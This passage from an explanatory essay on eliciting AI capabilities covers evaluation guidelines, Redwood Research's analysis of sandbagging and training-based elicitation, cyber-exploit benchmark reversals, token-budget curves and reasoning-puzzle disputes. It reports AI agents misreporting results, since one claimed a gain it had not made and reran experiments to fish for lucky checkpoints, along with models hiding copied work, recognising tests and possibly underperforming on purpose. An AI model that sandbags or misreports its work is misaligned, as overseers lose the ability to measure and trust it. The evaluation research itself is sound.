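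Another part covers what the AI Security Institute calls elicitation craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might improve its performance, although they can only try the techniques they know.

The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and it has not tried to put all of the craft into the checklist. It treats the more intuitive or creative parts as "evolving norms" that its staff develop together, with a working group to coordinate them. A newcomer would presumably learn these by working with experienced colleagues, as the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov how much grease to leave on a crystal, so an outsider who has only the checklist may miss them.

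A year later, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI drew on the UK protocol in guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends dividing the test questions into three sets:

- two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves
- typically 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
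- typically 20–30% for the final evaluation, which nobody looks at during tuning

According to the network, tuning on the questions that produce the reported score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But scoring the model only on questions set aside for the end makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator sets aside 25 of 100 questions, a model that would get half of such questions right on average could easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%. The network says the split percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that an evaluator with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

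The network also asks evaluators to record each change they make, including settings they later discard, why they made it and what effect it had. This is close to the record of difficulty that Collins wanted physicists to publish. The evaluators' record would let a reader see, for instance, that they had tried only three prompts.

Before the main run, evaluators should check that the model's results on the exploratory questions are broadly consistent with scores published by the developer or others. This calibration check can reveal a badly configured copy of the model, but not a weakness that their own evaluation shares with the published ones.

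The network's document covers automatically graded tests of models, leaves evaluations of AI agents mostly to other guides, and does not discuss how to interpret results. Separate test sets also protect mainly against scores that are too high. An elicitor who never thinks of the right prompt will get a low score on every set, however carefully they separate the sets and record the work.

### What the EU code asks for

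Developers sign the EU's code of practice voluntarily, but those that do are committed by the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* to using elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Its examples are fine-tuning the model and adjusting its harness, tools, prompt, usage limits and the computing power it gets while answering.

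The requirement sets no minimum number of attempts and no point at which an evaluator may stop. A developer would have to show compliance through its methods and the resources it provided. The code is more specific about resources:

- Evaluators should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method of their own or three years' work in the field would indicate this.
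- They should have adequate access to the model, including, where it exists, a version trained to be helpful with everything.
- They should have enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.
- They should have enough computing power, staff and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that might lower the score.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. If they search and can't find any, they must allow for the extra uncertainty.

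A regulator can check most of these conditions without knowing what the model can do, and can easily recognise a poor effort. METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days in, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. That may not have been an evaluation under the code, but it suggests why the code specifies a length of time for testing.

Showing that elicitation was good enough is much harder. A "state of the art" standard measures an elicitor only against other elicitors, and all of them may fall well short of what the model can do. Public reports may also be too vague to judge. In its comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI reported using harnesses, prompting and extra training on GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not specify which evaluations used which technique.

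Developers may instead show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act, the law behind the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### Redwood Research's argument that elicitation can bound risk

Guidelines describe what an elicitor should do, but anyone making a safety decision also needs a reason to believe that following them was enough. Redwood Research sets out what that reason would have to include.

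If the danger comes from human users, the evaluator only has to show that the testers have more skill and labour than the people they stand in for. A record of success with earlier models would help, though methods often transfer poorly to new ones. When others publish better methods, the testers can use them too. The comparison holds only for a fixed set of conditions, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating it works while the model stays on the developer's own servers. Once someone has stolen the model or the developer has published its parameters, the developer cannot withdraw it if a later evaluation produces a higher score.

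For what a model might do by itself, evaluators who train it on some dangerous tasks and measure it on others have to defend a chain of claims:

1. The evaluators have identified the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
2. If the model would underperform in one of these ways on the test tasks, it would also do so on the training tasks.
3. Underperforming during training lowers the model's reward, or its score at imitating good examples.
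4. Training then removes the underperformance, including on the test tasks.

If all four claims hold, a low score on the test tasks is good evidence that the model can't do them. Redwood Research identifies ways most of the claims could fail.

Nobody can be certain they have listed every way a model might underperform. Builders of the TEA laser, for example, would not have thought to list the length of a lead. But an omission need not ruin the evaluation if evaluators train the model, because training penalises poor performance whatever its cause. It matters more if they rely on prompting alone, because they then have to think of each obstacle to get around it.

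Training is more likely to address underperformance that affects many tasks. General reluctance to do harm would probably show up on almost any dangerous task, so training on a few such tasks should reduce it. Sandbagging could affect far fewer tasks. If evaluators randomly split ten tasks evenly between training and testing, and the model sandbags on only one, there is a 50% chance that training doesn't include that task. The chance that training misses every sandbagged task falls to 22% if there are two and 8% if there are three. However, sandbagging on only a few tasks could produce an odd pattern of scores that evaluators might notice.

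Evaluators could make the training tasks more like the test tasks, but then training might teach the ability instead of revealing it. In the interview with Anthropic's researchers, Bowman gave the example of phishing emails. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples might repeat the template it had seen, while a model trained on only a handful might still do badly even if it had the ability to do well.

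Training penalises underperformance only if the people or programs that grade the work can recognise a better answer. Recognising one is easy when a program can check whether a software attack works. It is harder when human graders must judge work beyond their own ability, though they can spend a week checking what a model produced in five minutes.

Imitation training may also fail if the model can tell its own writing from someone else's. It could then copy good examples faithfully during training and still do badly when it writes for itself. To prevent this, trainers could mix human and model text unpredictably, or reward the model for its own attempts.

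The final claim, that training removes what it penalises, has some support. A few examples are enough to stop a model refusing requests, and "do not sandbag" may be just as simple to teach. But a model that rarely sandbags loses little reward by doing so, so training may not remove the habit. Training by reward also works only on behaviour the model tries. If the model avoids a good strategy, trainers can tell it to use that strategy and check that it does, but only if they already know the strategy.

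An evaluator might instead argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. When it made these suggestions, Redwood Research thought models were barely capable of such deceptive reasoning. By November 2025, METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise that METR was testing it. Recognising a test is only one part of sandbagging, but evaluators can rely less on a model's ignorance than before.

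The conclusion depends on all four claims, so moderate doubt about each one adds up. Suppose an evaluator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 66%. If the elicitation would miss the ability whenever any claim was false, its power d could be as low as 0.66. At that power, a model that had a 30% chance of having the ability before the test would still have about a 13% chance after failing it.

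Redwood Research considers direct tests, such as trials on password-locked models, the best support for these claims. But concealment that researchers plant in a model may not resemble concealment that arises naturally, and nobody can run such a test on an ability that has not yet been observed.

### Declaring the assumption

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also recognize that a model can fail a test and still be unsafe, but they draw a stricter conclusion. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that a developer who treats a low score as evidence of safety is assuming that the evaluators considered all the relevant dangers, chose good proxy tasks and elicited the model's abilities adequately. They want regulators to make developers state these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say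 development should stop if a justification for a high-risk system is inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify assuming that its elicitation is adequate when the danger is misuse. Evaluators can have advantages such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training, while ordinary users get only monitored access. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would have to come close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming this, because there may be a better method that nobody knows of, or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

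Redwood Research divides the problem in nearly the same way. Its claims are a worked example of the justification that Barnett and Thiergart ask for, and it finds many ways those claims could fail, which supports their view that nobody can yet give a complete justification. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Redwood Research thinks companies that want to keep risk low can use simplifying approximations for now, if they explain them clearly and have good reasons for them. Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations for the information they provide, but would not let a developer use them to argue that a system is safe.

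Their rule could stop work on a harmless model merely because nobody could prove that its evaluators had searched well enough. They would accept this because otherwise a developer could benefit from its own failure to find a capability. In practice, the outside experts would also need some way to judge whether the elicitation was adequate, which is the original problem, although they would at least have specific claims to examine.

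Developers can declare an assumption without justifying it. For the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of this and other assurances beside the assumptions they supported, and said it had not independently verified the assurances. Readers could see which assumptions the conclusion depended on, but they had to trust OpenAI that those assumptions were true.

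METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to improve significantly on their score. Evaluators do not have to rule out that someone who tried a hundred strategies might find one that worked. METR recommends that, ideally, another team then try to beat the score. If that team succeeds by a wide margin, the first team's expectation was wrong, even if the model's true limit is still unknown. If it fails, how much the failure supports the first team's expectation depends on how differently the two teams worked.

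## A low cybersecurity score raised by a second team

METR recommends that a second team try to beat the first team's score, and a team at Google did so in 2024. Researchers at Meta tested whether language models could exploit flaws in software and found that none did well. Two months later, the Google researchers gave two of the same models tools, room to reason and more attempts. On one type of task, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the highest possible.

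### Meta's test

In Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a flawed program of about 100 lines and has to find an input that exploits the flaw. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. They also produced a working solution for each random program, so models could not have failed because the task was impossible.

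Google later repeated two types of task, buffer overflow and memory corruption. In a buffer overflow, an input is too long for the memory set aside for it and overwrites the data next to it. A model scored 0.5 for overwriting that data and 1.0 for replacing it with a required value. In the memory corruption tasks, which were more varied, it scored 1 for making the program fail and 0 otherwise.

Meta tested its own Llama and CodeLlama models and OpenAI's GPT models, asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Most models scored 0 on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense" in their present state, though they expected scores to improve as models got better at coding.

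### What Google's team changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. They thought Meta had made the tasks unrealistically hard. Each model received a whole program and had to reply with a single answer, without writing out any reasoning. A human researcher would instead form a guess, test it and revise it.

Their harness, Naptime, lets a model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run calculations and watch the program as it runs. An automatic check shows whether an answer works. A model could make up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each, and the best one counted. Glazunov and Brand tested two of the OpenAI models from Meta's study and two newer models from Google, and reran Meta's original prompt for comparison.

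| Task and model | Meta's paper | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buffer overflow** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
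| **Memory corruption** | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Google announced scores up to twenty times higher. That figure compares GPT-4 Turbo's average score on a single attempt at a buffer overflow (0.05) with its best score from ten or more attempts (1.00). Extra attempts explain only part of the gain, since twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached 0.20 and a single attempt with Naptime reached 0.71.

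The gain on memory corruption was smaller and had more causes. Glazunov and Brand first reported 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo, then noticed that some of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55, the figure in the table. They had also added a more reliable way to detect memory errors. That change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32 on the original programs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime on a single attempt, and did better with it only when given repeated attempts.

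### What the higher scores prove

Anyone can run the program to check an answer, so the reversal shows that Meta's scores understated what these models could do. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt on buffer overflows, the models never produced a full solution. Their only successes were partial, which required just an input of roughly the right length. The GPT models did better than the Gemini models because the length of their answers varied more. Meta's method therefore had almost no chance of revealing a full solution, even from a model that could solve nearly every task with tools.

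An expert could have spotted this weakness in the test without seeing a higher score. Glazunov and Brand criticized the test by comparing it with how people find security flaws.

Naptime's scores did not establish the models' limits either. GPT-4 Turbo had reached the test's maximum score of 1.00 on buffer overflows, so the test could not measure any ability beyond that. Glazunov and Brand quickly found further gains for the other models. Both Meta's prompt and their own had left out that the model needed to find and exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on buffer overflows from 0.26 to 0.72. On the original memory corruption tasks, doubling the number of steps in each attempt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand had not searched extensively for the best settings.

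Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed substantial progress before they would matter much to security researchers' daily work. By November 2024, Project Zero had used a successor to Naptime, built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find a flaw in the database software SQLite that was previously unreported and had not been planted for a test (Willison, 2024).

### Whether a harness reveals an ability or supplies one

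One could object that Naptime did some of the work itself. It handled the arithmetic, showed the model what was in memory and picked out the correct answers. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo never had the ability, and only the combination of model and harness did. (A similar doubt arises over whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it.)

Running several models in the same harness partly answers this. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on buffer overflows and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 0.21, so the harness alone was not enough. But Glazunov and Brand thought the missing sentence had held GPT-3.5 Turbo back too, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between the models. It also can't show how much of a score is due to the model.

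Dividing the credit between a model and its harness matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what people could do with the model, because people can build harnesses too. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025) tested how far an attacker could improve a model without outside help. They acknowledged that outside knowledge would make it unclear whether the model had contributed to the risk, so they allowed no hints and no stronger model, only feedback on whether each attempt had worked.

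They used an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and a harness that others had published. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness to find hidden text. The model could try again, take more steps, rewrite its own prompt, redesign its workflow or train on its own successes. Its success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting rate, using eight hours on one high-end chip. The test had only 36 puzzles, from a competition for high-school students, but the improvement took little computing power and came largely from the model's own work.

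Wei and colleagues also point out a limit to this reply. An attacker can make repeated attempts on a copy of a program, but a live system may lock an account after a few failures, so a best-of-twenty score may overstate what someone could do against such a system.

### How scores rise with effort

An effort curve plots a model's performance against the effort that goes into eliciting it, measured in attempts, staff time or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If a model has probability q of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

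1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but a 63% chance in 1,000. A plot of its successes against attempts would probably look completely flat for the first 20 attempts.

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, published results on the effect of larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, larger budgets had rarely helped older models much, because they lost track of long tasks and could not recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a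 test with a small budget could miss abilities that many users could afford to bring out.

Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each gain required twice as much additional budget as the one before. This trend doesn't show where the success rate would stop rising.

Some evaluators knowingly use a low budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute used a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness so that it could compare models over time, although this understated what they could do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

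The token limit also affects estimates of the longest task a model can complete. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, that length rose to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set was 12 hours when AISI described the set in May 2026.

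### When a flat curve is evidence of a limit

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports effort curves from seven benchmarks. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The researchers counted a curve as still rising if the last doubling of the budget added more than about 0.3 percentage points. With five runs per task, two successes during that doubling would have met the threshold, so some of these curves may have been nearly flat.

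Another test was The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated company network that AISI divided into 32 steps. Two of the five models levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview probably did so because it was already completing most of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed few, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. The best evidence for this is that newer models kept improving in much the same set-up, so neither the network nor the harness prevented progress, though the harness could have suited the newer models better.

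A curve can also flatten because the method has reached its limit. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with Meta's prompt to level off near 0.50 on buffer overflows, however many attempts a model made, because the prompt produced only partial solutions. More attempts would have made that wrong estimate look more certain, much as repeated measurements did with the Glasgow group's sapphire.

Feedback can change the point at which a model stops improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving when nobody told it whether its answers were right. When the researchers told it after each answer, it was still improving at the limit of five million tokens. People with real questions don't usually get that feedback, but hackers often do because they can see whether an attack worked.

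Sometimes a model is stuck and needs a fresh start. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with repeated independent ones using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the best of ten independent runs competes with one other run, each of the eleven is equally likely to be best, so the ten win with odds of ten to one. A run made ten times longer must therefore gain 400 points to match ten separate runs. All the systems tested kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets their gains fell below this rate. An evaluator who sees a long run levelling off can split the same budget into several shorter runs.

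*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that extra budget helped models attack systems but brought no meaningful gain when they had to investigate an attack from its records. The models often got stuck, using the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the crucial clue.

Models may also stop before using their full budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two AI agents had money, computing power and days of time, and both stopped after using less than half of one of their budgets. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. Raising the limit for such a model would leave its score flat whatever its ability, so evaluators need to check how much of the budget it used.

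AISI's results suggest a way to judge whether a token budget is large enough without relying on the score. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens, and a week's work requires billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that fails such a task with 2.5 million tokens probably had too small a budget. The estimate is rough because the number of tokens needed varies widely between tasks, and the data include only tasks that some model solved.

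A flat curve is therefore good evidence of a limit if the budget was large enough for the task, the model used it, and the curve stays flat when evaluators change the harness, the feedback and the way they divide the attempts. Even then, it is evidence only about the methods they tried. No effort curve for Meta's prompt would have shown the gain from Naptime, because that gain came from people redesigning the test. None of the curves described here measures the staff time spent on that kind of redesign.

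### Where performance stands now

The scores from 2024 are almost no guide to current models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this second test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

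In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest simulated network so far. AISI had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the models a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

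The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. This weakens the objection that the harness supplies the ability, because the models made part of the harness themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same network. Its successors' results show that the task was possible and that the harness worked for at least some models, so this failure is more informative than Meta's low scores were.

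Failures on the hardest tasks remain difficult to interpret. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved every task on finding and exploiting flaws in one set of exercises. It solved only 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and none in the most difficult group. Irregular had planted no flaws in those systems, so unlike Meta's researchers, it had no known solution to prove that each challenge was possible. A failure could also mean that the system had no exploitable flaw.

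## Negative findings about reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Google's team overturned Meta's low scores by getting better ones from the same models. In a dispute that began in June 2025, critics attacked the test itself, and some of their objections did not depend on new scores. The dispute was over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers gave the models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain point. They suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the result.

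### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Apple team used puzzles because the answers to standard mathematics tests may have leaked into the models' training data. Puzzles also let the team raise the difficulty one step at a time without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
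| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Row N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | No single formula | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to N | By 30 blocks |

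River Crossing has no single formula for the length of its solution because the length also depends on how many people the boat holds (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026).

The study mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, comparing each with a counterpart that answers without reasoning at length first. It collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. A program then replayed the moves in each answer and failed the whole answer if any move was wrong.

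The ordinary models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored close to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

### Impossible puzzles and answers too long to write

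*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple paper written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple team had kept the boat at three seats while adding pairs, and six or more pairs cannot cross in such a boat. Confirming this requires no knowledge of language models. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, which makes at most 8,192 arrangements, so a computer can follow every legal crossing from the start and find that none gets everyone across.

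Any solver would have scored zero on these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from the revised version of Apple's paper, explaining that from six pairs the best boat has four seats and the puzzle becomes a different kind of problem. They maintain that their finding stands, because most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. Lawsen overreached here too when he wrote that models had lost marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, since he gives no example of a model doing so.

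Lawsen estimates that a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, the list of moves for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and fits under the token limit, but the list for 13 disks needs about 82,000 and doesn't. The revised paper stops at 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, since the prompt told models to include the complete list of moves both in their working and in their answer. A model that did so would have needed about 82,000 tokens.

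Lawsen also quotes the Blocks World prompt as asking for the *minimum* sequence of moves, and finding that is much harder than finding any sequence that works. The scoring program accepted any valid sequence, so a model might have spent effort looking for the shortest one for no extra credit. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

### Failures well inside the limit

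None of this explains why models failed at eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version seemed to explain it because he assumed that models rewrote the whole list so far after every move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Commenters pointed out that models do not work this way. Lawsen corrected the calculation, which moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks, but he kept his conclusion, arguing instead that models misjudged how much room they had and chose to stop early. His evidence was a Twitter post showing a model that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

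If a model cuts a list of moves short to save space, the list should end early without a wrong move. Shojaee and colleagues report that in the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255, which seems more like a mistake than a deliberate shortcut. But they had discarded answers that did not follow the requested format, which may have removed some of the lists that ended early.

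Small errors can add up over a long answer. A model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right has only about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it succeeded 98% of the time, the same error rate per move would let it complete all 255 moves for eight disks about 85% of the time. It did worse than that, so something about the larger puzzle made each move harder to get right.

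Later tests support the same conclusion. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth without end. These runs did not require one long answer, but a single mistake could still spoil the solution.

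On River Crossing, the re-run by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supports the critics. It used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because the same two steps solve it: two pairs row over, then one pair rows back. Repeating them gets everyone across in 197 crossings, and no actor ever leaves their own agent. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, but little trouble with two-seat puzzles, including one on which the models Apple tested had collapsed. So the early collapse on River Crossing was at least partly due to those particular models.

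This reply also contains a slip. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that five pairs are hardest with three seats because larger groups have more solutions, but the rule they quote earlier in the same paper implies that larger groups have no solution.

### Whether a program counts as a solution

Lawsen also objected that the Apple team had asked for the wrong kind of answer. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have contained 32,767 moves. Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result, and only one of the models he names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was central to Apple's study.

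Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one without working anything out. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam, when the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student understands.

Running either test again could not settle this, because the two sides were measuring different abilities. One side measured whether the model could write a program that solves the puzzle, and the other measured whether it could carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. A model can do the first but not the second. The program should count when evaluators want to know what people could get from the model, since anyone can run it, but not when they want to know whether the model can keep track of a long procedure by itself.

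Shojaee and colleagues at Apple ran an experiment that bears on the second ability. They put a solving procedure in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is fair evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps, though a critic suggested that they already knew the procedure and so gained nothing from seeing it. The team responded by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the procedure in that prompt was a trial-and-error search that tries each legal move and goes back when stuck. It does not tell the model which move to make, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that models cannot follow instructions.

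The evidence still shows that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long Hanoi solutions with the prompts researchers tried, even when the solutions fitted easily within the limit, but it does not show a fundamental barrier. All these tests used models released by autumn 2025, and the tower sizes at which those models failed don't indicate where current models would fail. Since the older models could already write the program, a current agent that runs its own code should be able to print the full list of moves for towers far larger than eight disks.

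### Epoch AI's test of invention

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported a failure at the much harder task of inventing a new way to train a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 up to 3,000 hours each on a specialised chip to develop a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique, invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

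On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar lengths of time and counted only the part of the method it considered within the task. Like the puzzle results, Sol's result depends partly on what is counted, but it is low either way. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique had not produced one.

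Epoch's design avoids some of the faults in Apple's. The human paper shows that a large gain was possible, and the agents had computing worth thousands of dollars. Epoch's staff also examined the submissions and transcripts instead of accepting the reported scores. They found that both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, which can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". These errors raised the result, unlike the losses that lowered the sapphire readings, so removing them made the failure clearer.

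Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic released while it was finishing the study. Both models seemed to have memorised SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the published gain.

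Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both having ideas and carrying them out. But something in the set-up may have held every agent back, in which case the original failures are weaker evidence about agents' ability to invent. Many Labs 4 had a similar difficulty, since nobody in it produced the effect, with or without expert help. A researcher who knows SDPO well could help distinguish the two explanations by running it in the same environment with the same budget. If the researcher got the full gain, that would rule out the environment and the budget as the cause, though the agents' harness might still be responsible.

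Agents in another project did train a model successfully. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents raised a small open model's average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3 in 104 hours, for about $12,000, compared with 66.5 for the version trained by the model's own developer. The agents' version also matched the developer's on a second set of tasks held back for the final test. The agents combined known methods, so their success does not contradict Epoch's finding about new ones. It does make it less likely that a general inability to run training experiments explains Epoch's finding, but it leaves open how much Epoch's agents would have gained from a different harness.

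Epoch's agents could also give up early, so their large budget does not guarantee a thorough attempt. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Rubric Optimization* that leading models do not make full use of their resources by default. In their test, an agent must infer a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scores. Fable 5 beat every other model when given few scores, but it did not improve when given the largest number.

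Owen and Bye describe their results as preliminary. The results are based on a single invention, and Epoch plans to repeat and expand the test. The study does not seem to have drawn a public rebuttal like the one Apple's study drew.

### Checks that do not depend on the result

Franklin argued that physicists can find fault with a detector before they agree about gravity waves. Evaluators can examine a model's reported failure in the same way. None of these checks requires them to know what the model can do:

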